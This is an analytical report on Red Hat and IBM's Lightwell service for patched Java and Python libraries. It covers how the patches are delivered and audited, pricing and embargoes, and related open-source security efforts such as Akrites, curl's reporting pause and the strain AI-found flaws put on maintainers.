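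Red Hat describes delivery after that as automatic, which is only partly true for Java. Maven, another common build tool, normally fetches the exact version listed in a program's build file. If that version is 5.3.17, Maven won't substitute 5.3.17.rhlw-00001. Somebody has to change it, so the setup instructions include adding a patched dependency and checking that the result has the suffix. If the bank connects the repository but forgets this step, its program will still build normally but will contain the flaw.

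Transitive dependencies make the job harder, because the bank's build file may not mention them. *Manage Java transitive dependencies with Lightwell rebuilds* (Marušák, 2026) describes hundreds of them beneath a program's direct dependencies. Suppose the payment program uses a reporting library that depends on version 5.3.17 of a text library. The reporting library's developers chose that version, and the bank can't easily change it.

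The bank can, however, override the version that the reporting library requests. Maven keeps only one version of each library, and when requests conflict it picks the one declared nearest to the program, as Dirigible's *How dependency versions are decided* explains. If the bank names 5.3.17.rhlw-00001 in its own build file, the reporting library will therefore use the patched version too.

A program with 300 transitive dependencies could need 300 overrides, and somebody has to update an entry whenever Red Hat releases a new build of that library. One of Marušák's three strategies for managing these libraries is to pin versions with a script that generates a BOM, or bill of materials. In Maven, a BOM lists the library versions a program should use, whereas an SBOM lists the components it already contains. With the script, developers can update hundreds of versions at once, and an auditor can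 compare the old list with the new one.

Guijarro said that Red Hat is finding customers that have the same library hundreds of times, in different versions and variants. A large company in that position may need a separate backport for each version, and it still has to test every program that uses one. In *Test Lightwell dependency upgrades locally*, Parzygnat (2026) blames hours of wasted work on remote test systems, slow automated checks and complicated configurations, and offers a sample project for trying upgrades on a developer's own machine. This may shorten testing, but it won't shorten the wait for a maintenance slot.

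Red Hat's instructions for Python customers make its repository the default package source, in place of the public Python Package Index (PyPI). If Lightwell lacks a package, the build could fail unless the customer also connects another source. Red Hat's *Get started with Lightwell Network* suggests first running Lightwell Lens, a tool that checks how many of an application's dependencies are in Lightwell's catalogue.

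Customers also come to depend on the subscription. Only current members can use the repositories, so a bank that cancelled would have to keep its own copies of the patched packages or return to the flawed versions. Even with copies, it would get no further fixes.

### What an auditor can learn

Banks also have to show auditors what they are running, and Lightwell supplies several records for this purpose.

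An **SBOM** lets the auditor find which of the bank's programs contain a flawed library. According to Red Hat's *Get help with the Lightwell Network*, the Java packages use the CycloneDX SBOM format and the Python packages use SPDX, so a bank that runs both languages needs tools that read both formats.

**Build provenance** is a signed record of the source code that went into a package and the system that built it. An auditor can use it to check that a package came from Red Hat's build system and from the source Red Hat named. Red Hat says Lightwell's builds meet Level 3 of the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) standard. Level 3 requires the build system to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing keys away from the code it is building, so malicious code in a library can't easily forge the library's record.

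InfoQ (2026) describes the wider problem as proving where software came from, how it was built and whether anyone has modified it. An auditor can use provenance records to check these things, but not to check whether a patch works. A faulty patch that Red Hat built on a secure system would still have a valid record.

**VEX** (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a supplier's statement about whether a known flaw affects a particular product. If a scan reports a flaw in the text library, the auditor can look for a VEX statement that the patched build is no longer affected. The statement is Red Hat's own judgement, so the auditor still has to decide whether to trust it. Red Hat promises to release VEX data only "as appropriate", so some fixes may not have it.

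### How a backport can fail

A patch written for the current version of a library may not protect an older one. Suppose the current version checks the length of every incoming message in one place, and the maintainers fixed a flaw by correcting that check. In the older version 5.3.17, four functions read messages, and each does its own checking. A backport that corrects only one of them may stop the known attack but leave the other three vulnerable. Many of the wrong patches in PatchBench had a similar fault.

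A correct fix can also break a program that relied on the old behaviour. For example, a library might accept payment files with badly formed dates, which an attacker could use to crash it. The patched version rejects these files, so the overnight payment run would stop if a partner bank still sends them.

Red Hat tests whether a patched package preserves the original behaviour, but it can't test every customer's programs, and sometimes a patch has to change the original behaviour because it is unsafe. If a patch broke one of its programs, the bank would have to find the cause largely by itself, since the support policy doesn't cover debugging customers' code or technical help with applying patches.

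Even when the patch works, a security scanner may not recognise it. Scanners often compare version numbers with public lists of affected versions. If the list for a flaw covers everything before 5.3.18, a scanner may treat 5.3.17.rhlw-00001 as vulnerable and raise an alarm. The bank's staff then have to show that the alarm is false, possibly after every scan. More dangerously, a scanner that can't parse the suffix might skip the package and miss a newer flaw fixed only in 5.3.17.rhlw-00002.

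To address this, Red Hat publishes VEX data and records in the Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) format, which scanners can use to work out which versions a flaw affects. The data helps only if the customer's scanner reads it. The help page offers OSV downloads for Java packages but lists none for Python.

### Which languages Lightwell covers

Reports disagree about Python. *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act* (Rudra, 2026) described Python in October as part of the roadmap, along with JavaScript and .NET. IBM's product page, *Lightwell* (2026), also names Java as the initial focus and lists PyPI among the planned expansions.

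Python was available from July. The launch announcement included it, and the July 24 guide gives separate addresses for Validated and Remediated Python packages. Red Hat's *Lightwell Network Demo* (2026), from July 30, shows both repositories for both languages, using the cryptography library as an example. IBM's page already had the same wording about planned languages in June, before the launch, so IBM probably never updated that sentence. All the flaws in the October announcement were in Java libraries, so Rudra may have been describing where Red Hat would search for new flaws next.

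It is less clear how many Python libraries Red Hat has patched. The Python guide uses numpy 2.3.5.rhlw-00001 as its example of a patched package, but Python's standard rules don't allow that version format. The example was probably adapted from the Java instructions, so it is weak evidence that a patched numpy exists. Customers who depend on Python should check each library with Lens before subscribing.

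Support for JavaScript, .NET and Go was still planned. FOSS Force listed npm, the main JavaScript package system, among Lightwell's formats in July, but Red Hat's guide from the same month gives addresses only for Java and Python.

Red Hat promises to fix high-priority vulnerabilities in the catalogue's libraries, but not every flaw. It decides which vulnerabilities qualify based on how severe they are, how easy they are to exploit and how widely they matter. IBM advertises patches "with SLAs" (service-level agreements), but Red Hat's list of what Network members receive includes no deadline for fixes. A bank may therefore have to wait for a patch that is very important to its own systems but not to most other customers.

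### The record by December

At launch, the catalogue had more than 6,500 packages. IBM alone uses more than 62,000 open-source packages, so Lightwell covered at most about a tenth of them. It may have covered even fewer, because the announcement doesn't make clear whether the 6,500 are libraries or versions of libraries. If Red Hat had patched ten versions of each library, for example, the catalogue would have covered only about 650 libraries.

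Red Hat and IBM expect the catalogue to grow from thousands of packages to millions, but they set no date for this. To reach millions soon, they would probably have to count each version separately, which would be reasonable because each old version can need its own backport and tests.

On October 6 the companies announced that they had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries. *IBM, Red Hat patch old open source vulnerabilities* (Gibson, 2026) reports that they had also backported the fixes. These flaws had no public fix to copy, so if the figure is right, Lightwell can do more than repackage other people's patches. That makes the figure a better sign of progress than the size of the catalogue.

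The figure of 400 doesn't show how severe the flaws were, how many customers have installed the fixes or how many fixes upstream projects have accepted. Red Hat can patch its own copy of a library without the maintainers' agreement, so the 400 could include flaws that maintainers would dismiss as harmless. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard, which counts flaws that projects have patched upstream.

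On December 1, Lightwell Network went on sale through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for business software. According to IBM, customers buy it through private offers and can pay with money they have already committed to spend with Amazon. This makes buying easier but doesn't change the patches. The announcement included no new total for the catalogue or for the flaws fixed.

No one outside the companies appears to have checked either the 6,500 packages or the 400 flaws. Rudra's information came from Red Hat, and neither Gibson nor Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, mentions an independent check. The launch announcement cites outside figures, such as the security company Black Duck's average of 581 vulnerabilities per codebase, but they describe the problem Lightwell is meant to solve, not its results. Subscribers can verify the signature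 and build record of any package they download. Outsiders could check the 400 flaws only if Red Hat identified them and linked each one to its patch. They could then test the patches and see which ones the maintainers had accepted.

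## Lightwell's clearinghouse, its money and its relations with open-source projects

On May 28, IBM and Red Hat announced Project Lightwell, which they said would include a catalogue of patched libraries and a clearinghouse where companies could report flaws in confidence and receive fixes before the flaws became public. IBM named eleven financial firms that were already helping to shape it: the card networks Visa and Mastercard, and the banks JPMorganChase, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, BNY, State Street and Royal Bank of Canada.

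Ashesh Badani, Red Hat's chief product officer, told The Stack that the idea came from customers who had access to Claude Mythos Preview and began to worry about how exposed they were. Red Hat first offered to secure the products it already sold them, but they wanted the same assurance for every open-source package they ran.

Gunnar Hellekson, who runs Lightwell, estimates that 60–70% of the software stack is open source with no commercial support, though he admits to fudging the number. In RedMonk's *Securing Enterprise Open Source with Coalitions and Clearing Houses* (2026), he says a bank that finds a flaw in this code has two bad options. It can write its own fix, but then it has to maintain its altered copy for as long as the application runs. Or it can report the flaw to the project and hope that somebody fixes it before the flaw becomes public.

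A clearinghouse lets companies share the cost of the first option. Ashley (2026) points out in *IBM and Red Hat Bet $5B on Curating the Open Source* that thousands of companies now check and repair the same flaws separately, and that a shared service is worthwhile only if enough of them join. He takes the eleven firms as a good sign, because large banks have the staff to do this work themselves and are unlikely to hand it over without a strong reason.

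### What the $5 billion covers

IBM did not disclose in the announcement what the $5 billion would pay for or over how many years. Its chief executive repeated the figure to investors in July, again without a period or a breakdown (Krishna (2026), in *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors*). In the same letter he gave both for IBM's quantum-computing plans, which call for more than $10 billion over five years for research, equipment, manufacturing, acquisitions and work with partners.

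IBM's $5 billion commitment probably runs over several years, includes spending that the company had already planned, or both. In the first half of 2026, IBM had $4.8 billion of free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment in equipment. On its July 22 earnings call, it still expected free cash flow to grow by about $1 billion over the year, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *International Business Machines Corporation (IBM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). It could hardly have expected that growth if it were about to spend an extra $5 billion in 2026.

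It is also unclear who the 20,000 engineers are. IBM said it would deploy them to help maintain upstream projects, sort reports, write patches and prepare releases. IBM's product page calls them "dedicated" and Poireault calls them "in-house", but neither word makes clear whether IBM hired them for Lightwell, moved them from other jobs or counted people who were already maintaining its products. If each engineer cost $150,000 a year and all 20,000 worked on Lightwell full time, they would cost $3 billion a year and use up the $5 billion in 20 months, before any spending on computing. So probably either many of them work on Lightwell only part of the time or IBM pays them from other budgets.

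Krishna's explanation of the business also makes the number puzzling. He told analysts that five years ago this work would have needed "an army of people", with experts in every open-source project. He said IBM had instead built a kind of factory in which AI models patch and test software, including projects where it has no human experts. Relying on AI in this way may make the business affordable, but it weakens the human check that Red Hat promises for every AI-written patch, because a reviewer who doesn't know a library is more likely to miss a mistake in it. Red Hat's chief executive, Matt Hicks, concedes in CRN's *Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks* that the company has less expertise in many of these libraries than in Linux, but he expects AI to help its engineers learn them faster.

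James Governor, who interviewed Hellekson for RedMonk (Red Hat is a client), saw the announcement as a return to IBM's old habit of naming a large sum to show the market what the company considers important. Until IBM publishes a budget, it is safest to read the $5 billion as a sign that Lightwell is a priority. Customers can't use it to judge how many patches to expect.

### What customers pay

An annual subscription costs slightly less than $1 million per customer account for Lightwell Network and about $5 million for Clearinghouse Premier, according to Hicks. He said Red Hat set prices low enough that no customer could do the same work for less, even if it were the best in the world at using AI. He expects to change the packaging, perhaps by industry or programming language, and tells customers to give him until January.

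Krishna estimated the market at $5 billion to $15 billion and said IBM would judge itself by how many hundreds of clients it signed up in the first months. Three hundred Network customers would bring in about $300 million a year, and at that rate the service would take more than 16 years to earn back $5 billion. Premier customers would shorten this considerably. IBM's announcements in May, July and August named the same eleven firms, so it is hard to tell how close it is to the target. *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* (Kovar, 2026) reports that in October Krishna described faster growth in Red Hat's bookings but linked it to companies running AI applications. That growth therefore doesn't show how well Lightwell is selling.

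Krishna told investors on the July call that Lightwell had released 7,500 "packages of remediations" in three weeks, and CRN reported them as patches. Earlier in the call, he had described them more precisely as package versions that Red Hat had either remediated or validated. Validated packages contain no patches, so the number of patches was lower than 7,500. By August 4 the package total had passed 8,000 and included fixes for 64 previously undisclosed flaws, according to IBM (2026).

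Subscribers still have to test and install the fixes they receive. IBM warns on its product page that preparing for Lightwell can take significant effort, and offers a two-week assessment to help. In August, Hicks expected that within about three months Red Hat would be releasing nearly as many fixes as customers could understand. He recommends filtering them with Concert, another IBM product.

Hellekson also told Governor that plenty of customers can't use the service yet, because their backlog of patches is already months long and joining would only make it longer. A salesman has little reason to volunteer this, so it is strong evidence that the delay at these companies is in applying patches rather than in getting the finished backports that Lightwell is designed to supply.

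### How Clearinghouse Premier works

Premier includes everything in the Network, and members can also report flaws and request fixes for the versions they run. For example, a bank might scan its payment program and find a previously unknown flaw in version 5.3.17 of a text library. It would check the finding and send it to the clearinghouse with the bank's identity removed, presumably so that no one who sees the report can learn which bank is vulnerable.

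Red Hat then decides how severe the flaw is, whether it affects that version and how to fix it. It writes the patch, builds and signs the package on its own systems, and delivers it to the bank under embargo. The bank installs the package without repeating all of that work, though it still has to test its own program. Rudra adds that members learn of flaws before the public does and know when to expect the fixes.

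Members therefore have a say in what gets fixed, but Red Hat decides. Before the launch, Badani described the cheaper tier as "read-only" and the premium one as a way to help choose which packages Lightwell covers. He thought places might be limited, and Red Hat had not yet decided whether industry bodies would take some for their own members.

At the July launch, only financial firms could join Premier. IBM said this was because each sector has specialised legal and disclosure rules, and it planned to add government, healthcare and telecommunications later. Red Hat opened Premier to any enterprise on October 6, as Rudra and Poireault reported. On December 1, IBM's product page still described Premier as for preselected customers, probably because IBM had not updated the text.

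IBM and Red Hat offered free access to more than 185 research universities and 100 charities and think tanks, all in the United States. They get the same library of finished fixes as Network customers. At the Network's price the offer would be worth about $285 million a year, but few of the institutions would have paid that, so it probably costs IBM little in lost sales.

| | Price | Who can join | When they get a fix |
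|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse Premier | About $5 million | Financial firms from July, any enterprise from October | First, under embargo |
| Lightwell Network | Just under $1 million | Any organisation since July | Usually after Premier members, sometimes still under embargo |
| Free programme | Nothing | Selected US universities, charities and think tanks since August | Probably the same as Network customers |
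| No subscription | Nothing | Everyone | When the upstream project releases it |

The difference between the first two rows may be small. Hellekson said that fixes go to the member first and then to the wider network, but Hicks tells Network customers to expect and apply some patches that are still under embargo.

A regional hospital is not on the list for free access unless it belongs to an eligible university, and $1 million a year is a lot for an organisation with a small security team. It is more likely to benefit through its software suppliers, if they subscribe, or by waiting for the upstream fix.

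### Who gets a fix first

The wait for an upstream fix is the most disputed part of Lightwell. Ashley warns that the service could split open source into a trusted tier for subscribers and an unsupported tier for everyone else, and make subscribers depend on a single company as intermediary.

Giving some companies early access to a fix can put others at greater risk, because a fix reveals the flaw and Lightwell's members receive the source code as well as the finished package. In an ordinary embargo, only the reporter, the maintainers and perhaps some distributors know about the flaw. If Lightwell signs up hundreds of companies, far more people could see the fix before outsiders can install it, and a single stolen password might be enough to leak it.

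The clearinghouse's list of unfixed flaws is also worth stealing. Removing the reporter's identity makes the list less useful to a thief, but IBM has named eleven early customers, and a thief could try the flaws on each of them. Every organisation that coordinates disclosure has this problem, including Anthropic, which has thousands of reports of unpatched flaws. But Lightwell's Premier members report flaws in software they are running, so a thief would know that the flaws on its list were worth trying against large companies.

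Red Hat replies that it has always worked this way. Guijarro compares Lightwell to Linux, where users can pay for commercial support or wait for the upstream patch. The companies call their approach "upstream-always" because they submit every security fix to the original project. Users who don't pay also benefit from fixes for flaws that nobody would otherwise have looked for, once those fixes reach a version they can use.

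The reply is only partly right, because although Red Hat has backported fixes and shared them upstream for decades, Hicks told CRN that AI is forcing it to change the order. Engineers could once describe most flaws openly because few people could turn one into an attack. Now that AI models can do it easily, he said, "we have to reverse this a bit" and give patches to "smaller trusted circles" first. Red Hat already did this to some extent for the worst flaws, and the practice is becoming the default.

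How much harm this does depends mainly on how long outsiders wait. Red Hat did not give The Stack a fixed period. It said it must weigh the time customers need to install a patch against the risk that someone will attack the flaw in the meantime, and that regulatory requirements vary by industry. A few days' wait would do little damage, but large companies often need months to install a fix, and if Red Hat waited for the slowest of them, everyone else would be exposed for months. A published limit, like the 90 days that Anthropic and Google use, would remove much of the objection.

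Accounts also differ on when maintainers get involved. In Poireault's description of Premier, Red Hat coordinates with the upstream project before building the package, to make sure the fix is technically acceptable. In RedMonk's summary, the fix reaches the upstream project last, and only if the project still has a maintainer. Both could be true if Red Hat consults maintainers privately and publishes the fix later. The order matters because maintainers know the code best. If they first see a patch after banks have installed it, they can't stop a bad one, and they have had no time to prepare a release for everyone else.

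Some projects will be slow to accept fixes even when Red Hat contacts them early. Badani said Red Hat doesn't want to maintain forks, its own separate copies of a project, while it waits for maintainers to work through a long queue of proposed changes. It may have to, since it has promised to maintain its own fix until the project accepts an adequate one. Badani agreed that this gives Red Hat a reason to get involved in projects that aren't moving fast enough, including some where it has had little presence. Hicks said Red Hat is also working with the Linux Foundation and Alpha-Omega on upstream security.

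Maintainers have to review extra patches, so extra help could be worth more to them. In May, IBM listed upstream maintenance among the engineers' jobs, but neither that announcement nor the July one includes an amount of money for maintainers or the number of projects that will get help.

### When a maintainer refuses embargoes

Red Hat can offer volunteer maintainers help and patches, but it can't make them keep vulnerabilities secret. A year before Lightwell, Nick Wellnhofer, the maintainer of libxml2, decided to stop doing so. Programs use this library to read XML, a common format for structured data, and Apple, Google and Microsoft all built it into their products. Brockmeier (2025), in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy*, describes how Wellnhofer had gradually taken over most of the work from the project's founder. He was unpaid and spent several hours a week on security reports.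 The project appears to have received about $11,000 in donations in total, $10,000 of it from Google.

On May 7, 2025, a researcher at a security company filed three reports. In one, the researcher described a flaw that could crash a program and asked Wellnhofer for a CVE number and an expected patch date, but did not offer a patch. Wellnhofer had already fixed about 100 similar bugs and did not consider them critical. The next day, he announced that libxml2 would treat security flaws like any other bug. He would publish each report as soon as it arrived, and maintainers would fix the flaw when they had time. He called most of the secrecy around security "just theater" and hoped that openness would bring in more contributors.

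Michael Catanzaro, a contributor to GNOME, the desktop project that libxml2 came from, worried that attackers would use the published flaws. He suggested other ways to reduce the workload and agreed that wealthy companies that depend on the library should supply maintainers. Wellnhofer said he would love to train new maintainers but had no candidates. He thought the big companies should either help improve libxml2 or stop using it, since it had never been good enough for browsers and operating systems. Brockmeier finds that claim hard to accept, because the project's own website had promoted the library as capable and portable.

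Other developers saw a wider problem with companies' demands on maintainers. Ariadne Conill argued that maintainers don't feel safe refusing companies' requests, because a refusal might hurt the project. Mike Hoye proposed a standard file in which a project could state that it promises no response times or disclosure schedules. Chris Siebenmann expected more maintainers to revolt. Their complaint applies to any service that sends volunteers more work on a company's timetable, though none of them was talking about Lightwell.

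Suppose a Premier member finds a flaw in a library with Wellnhofer's policy. (At present this could not be libxml2 itself, which is written in C, because Lightwell covers Java and Python.) Red Hat can write a patch and give it to members in secret, but the flaw becomes public as soon as Red Hat tells the project. If Red Hat reports the flaw early, attackers learn about it before members have installed the fix. If it waits until members are safe, the maintainer and the library's other users don't know about the flaw for longer. Red Hat has a commercial reason to wait, because waiting protects its paying customers.

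A finished patch would at least spare the maintainer some of the work that Wellnhofer complained about, and users could install the fix soon after the flaw became public. Someone would still have to review the patch and publish a release. If Red Hat paid an engineer to maintain the library, that engineer could do both. This is close to what Wellnhofer and Catanzaro had asked of the companies that use libxml2.

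## Other company launches and shared open-source efforts

Several other companies launched AI security products in spring 2026, mainly for customers who wanted to protect their own systems. Many of these companies also jointly fund efforts to repair open-source code for everyone.

### What the other companies offer

Microsoft's MDASH is a scanner that finds software flaws, including the 16 in Windows that the company announced in May. According to Converge Digest, Microsoft contributed MDASH in July to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 organisations working on open models and security tools. Open-source projects could benefit from running it on their own code, but if thousands of outsiders run it instead, maintainers will get even more reports.

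Besides its consulting service, Palo Alto Networks offers what it calls virtual patching, which blocks attacks at the network level but leaves the software flaw in place. For example, if an attacker can crash a bank's payment program by sending a message with an overlong name, the bank can set a device at the edge of its network to drop such messages. It can usually do this much sooner than it can test and install a new version of the program.

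The company is linking this service to Lightwell. In IBM's July launch announcement, Anand Oswal of Palo Alto Networks promised protection "without the risk of breaking production workflows". That promise is too strong, because a rule that is too broad will block genuine payments, while one that is too narrow will miss slight variations of an attack. The announcement gives no figures on how often either happens.

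Chainguard, an open-source security company, focuses on fixing flaws. In mid-June it unveiled its Athena project with JPMorganChase and BNY, two of the banks also helping to shape Lightwell. Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, said banks had used frontier models to find flaws they were not equipped to fix, as Poireault (2026) reported in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Red Hat's customers had told the company much the same.

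By its launch, Athena had processed over 20,000 findings and shipped more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*. That is about one patch for every ten findings, though some findings were probably duplicates or false alarms. It is unclear how many of the patches maintainers had accepted. OpenAI's count of 458 patches from Patch the Planet is smaller but more informative, because it includes only accepted patches.

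### Curl's month without security reports

When companies and researchers scan open-source code, their reports go to the same few maintainers. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, told Poireault in August that its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 messages a month, up from about nine. In May Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers kept finding the same flaws with the same AI tools.

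Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that curl was getting more than one report a day by late May, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports were better than ever, which made them harder to dismiss. He was spending almost all his working days checking them, writing patches and tracing when each mistake had entered the code. He asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, but didn't expect them to.

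Expert help could also add to maintainers' workload. In early June, an engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues to its team. A week later, the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from July 1 until the morning of August 3. The project would still accept ordinary bug reports. Customers with paid support contracts would keep their full service, but anyone else with an emergency would have to wait.

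This broke the rules of the CVE programme, which require organisations that issue their own CVE numbers, as curl does, to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg thought the body above curl in the programme could issue a number in an emergency, but it never had to. One report reached his private address, and he ignored it. The maintainers rested, reviewed changes that had been waiting and worked on neglected parts of the code. Stenberg (2026) reported in *What the bliss taught us* that several other projects also took a break.

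He said the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained from it, but said he would be surprised if they had. The lack of emergencies is only weak evidence that the pause was safe, because an attacker who knows of a secret flaw has good reason to use it quietly.

The rest did not reduce the number of reports. Since October 26, curl has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, on the same page as its ordinary bugs. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg explains how outsiders can follow each report and challenge the team's verdict. Over 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity, so the change covers nearly all of them. Each report takes as much work as before, but more people can share the work. Attackers also learn about the flaws sooner, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid. Wellnhofer's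 similar policy for libxml2 also covered serious flaws.

Curl still keeps reports of serious flaws private. On September 15, an Anthropic researcher using the company's open-source scanner reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours. Stenberg thought a successful attack would be extremely difficult and that most attempts would only crash the program, but the team still moved its next release forward by two weeks. The release, on October 14, fixed this flaw and 21 others (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Users waited 29 days for an urgent fix, nearly as long as the 33 days in 2012. If the same report had arrived on July 1, it could have gone unread for a month first.

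On November 5, after curl had signed up for regular scans, the same scanner sent it 45 reported vulnerabilities in one email. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner was good at finding mistakes, since 41 of the 45 were real, but poor at identifying which ones were security risks. Curl had also become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which reduces the number confirmed. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to write the fix. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl so far in 2026 and said the project might leave the scheme if the findings stayed this trivial.

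### Akrites

Akrites is meant to ease the burden on maintainers by placing a single team between them and the people who find flaws. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on June 25 with founders including the AI companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, the telecoms companies Ericsson and Vodafone, and Amazon, Cisco, Microsoft, IBM and Red Hat. Microsoft's Sandy Gupta said in July that Microsoft was already working with IBM and Red Hat in Akrites and would extend the collaboration to Lightwell, so these companies support both a free route for fixes and a paid one.

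Christopher Robinson, the technology chief of both OpenSSF and Akrites, says in TFiR's *AI Finds Open Source Vulnerabilities in Hours* that OpenSSF's members proposed a shared incident-response team four or five years ago, but that it didn't seem urgent. Glasswing and OpenAI's programme later gave large organisations access to much stronger models. Some of these organisations soon had hundreds of findings in other people's code and no agreed way to report them.

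Suppose a bank and a hospital both find the same flaw in an obscure library. Without coordination, the library's maintainer gets two long reports, possibly with conflicting patches. Under Akrites' plan, both reports go to its platform, where AI models help merge duplicates and draft a fix. Security engineers check the finding and take it to the maintainer, who decides what to do. If a critical library has no maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and release the fix itself.

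Robinson prefers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because Akrites can then analyse secret flaws without sending them to an outside company. He concedes that frontier models are better at combining several flaws into one attack. Akrites may therefore underestimate some flaws that look harmless on their own.

Each Akrites member pays a fee in one of three tiers and lends one to ten engineers, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026). Twenty members would supply 20 to 200 engineers, far fewer than the 20,000 IBM claims for Lightwell. Alpha-Omega is providing seed money for Akrites, but the launch announcement doesn't include an amount.

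By mid-August Robinson had received thousands of reports and estimated that 30% were duplicates. Merging them would help but still leave maintainers with about seven of every ten reports, so Akrites' checking and patching matter more than its sorting. The software for handling the reports was still a first draft, based on a system CERT/CC developed in 2020. Experts from the member companies were about to test its security by attacking it, a sensible precaution for a database of unfixed flaws. Robinson expected it to start taking automated reports in September. It is unclear whether it did, and Akrites does not appear to have published a count of fixes by December.

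Akrites' founders promise in their open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, to judge themselves by how many patches users deploy, not how many Akrites publishes. This is a better measure than any of the totals from Anthropic, OpenAI or Lightwell, but it is much harder to collect. Anyone can download an open-source library without telling its developers, so Akrites would have to persuade companies to report what they had installed. The founders also promise to help operators of critical infrastructure protect themselves before attackers strike. They don't say whether those operators would get fixes before the public. Such early access would raise the same objection as Lightwell's embargoes.

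There may also be too many initiatives like Akrites. Poireault lists five announced within about two months, including Lightwell, Athena and an alliance for the financial sector. In July the US government added Gold Eagle, a plan for its own vulnerability clearinghouse. If a bank reports a flaw to one initiative and a hospital reports it to another, the maintainer could again hear about it twice. Badani, of Red Hat, told The Stack that he expects two or three groups to remain after a shakeout.

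### Alpha-Omega

Alpha-Omega is a fund within the Linux Foundation that mostly gives out money and works alongside OpenSSF. Amazon, Google and Microsoft began supporting it about four years ago. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced another $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF from Anthropic, Amazon, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, including $2.5 million from Amazon. Anthropic gave more in April as part of Glasswing.

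By March, Alpha-Omega had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, an average of roughly $290,000. It pays for security audits and places security experts in open-source communities. Mark Ryland of Amazon credits it with helping to fix critical flaws in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and in PyPI. It also helped the Rust Foundation adopt a way of publishing packages that makes it harder for someone with a stolen password to release a tampered version.

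Alpha-Omega's co-founder Michael Winser now wants to bring AI security help to "hundreds of thousands of projects". Split among 100,000 projects, $12.5 million would be $125 each, perhaps an hour of a specialist's time, so Alpha-Omega must either choose a few projects or pay for tools that many can share. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, warned in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools are causing for security teams. He expected OpenSSF to help maintainers sort and process the reports.

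Alpha-Omega does not appear to have published a 2026 figure for how many flaws the grant money has fixed. OpenSSF's recent work includes guidance, which can save maintainers time, although somebody still has to read the flaw reports. In November, for example, it promoted a guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources*.

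### A fix for everyone, or a fix for the bank

Shared funding makes the most sense for a library that many organisations use. If 300 companies each patch their own copy of a flawed text library, they repeat the same work 300 times, and the next company to download the library still gets the flaw. But if the maintainers accept one good fix, it protects everyone who installs the new version, including a hospital that pays nothing. Brian Fox, whose company Sonatype maintains Maven Central, made this argument when Akrites launched. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, added that companies working separately would produce a confusing mixture of patches and altered copies.

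This does little for a bank whose payment program depends on a ten-year-old version, since even Akrites' promise to look after abandoned libraries covers only the latest version. The bank needs a tested backport by a set date, and volunteers can't promise that. Curl's maintainers owed answers only to users with paid contracts, so they broke no agreement with the bank by taking July off.

Lightwell sells backports, although its cheaper tier has no published deadline either. It also benefits from shared work, because Red Hat's engineers can adapt an upstream fix. Red Hat therefore has a commercial reason to help Akrites succeed, as long as fixes reach the projects early enough for Red Hat to use them.

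A bank could also pay the maintainers directly. Curl's support contracts fund developers who already know the code, and everyone gets the improvements they make. Stenberg thought the pause might persuade worried companies to buy one. None did, and he concluded that they were not worried. But they may have been slow, since a large company can rarely approve a new supplier within a month. Many also get curl as part of an operating system and may have assumed that the operating system's vendor would handle any emergency.

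## What has happened to attacks and patching since the launches

The companies behind the spring launches assumed that attackers with AI could now exploit flaws faster than people could patch them. Much of the public evidence comes from Google, which also sells defenses against such attacks. In its May post *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google warned about an AI-built exploit and mentioned CodeMender. In *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), it promoted Google AI Threat Defense alongside its November findings. Google's measurements may be right, but it has a commercial reason to stress the alarming ones. VulnCheck and Rapid7, which also sell security products, have published separate figures, and VulnCheck reached much calmer conclusions.

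### The first zero-day exploit linked to AI

On May 11, Google's threat-intelligence group announced that it had found, for the first time, a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), prominent criminal groups were planning to use it against many victims at once. The exploit was a script for getting past two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. Google told the tool's supplier about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. If so, the flaw was not a zero-day by the strict definition in Google's review of 2025.

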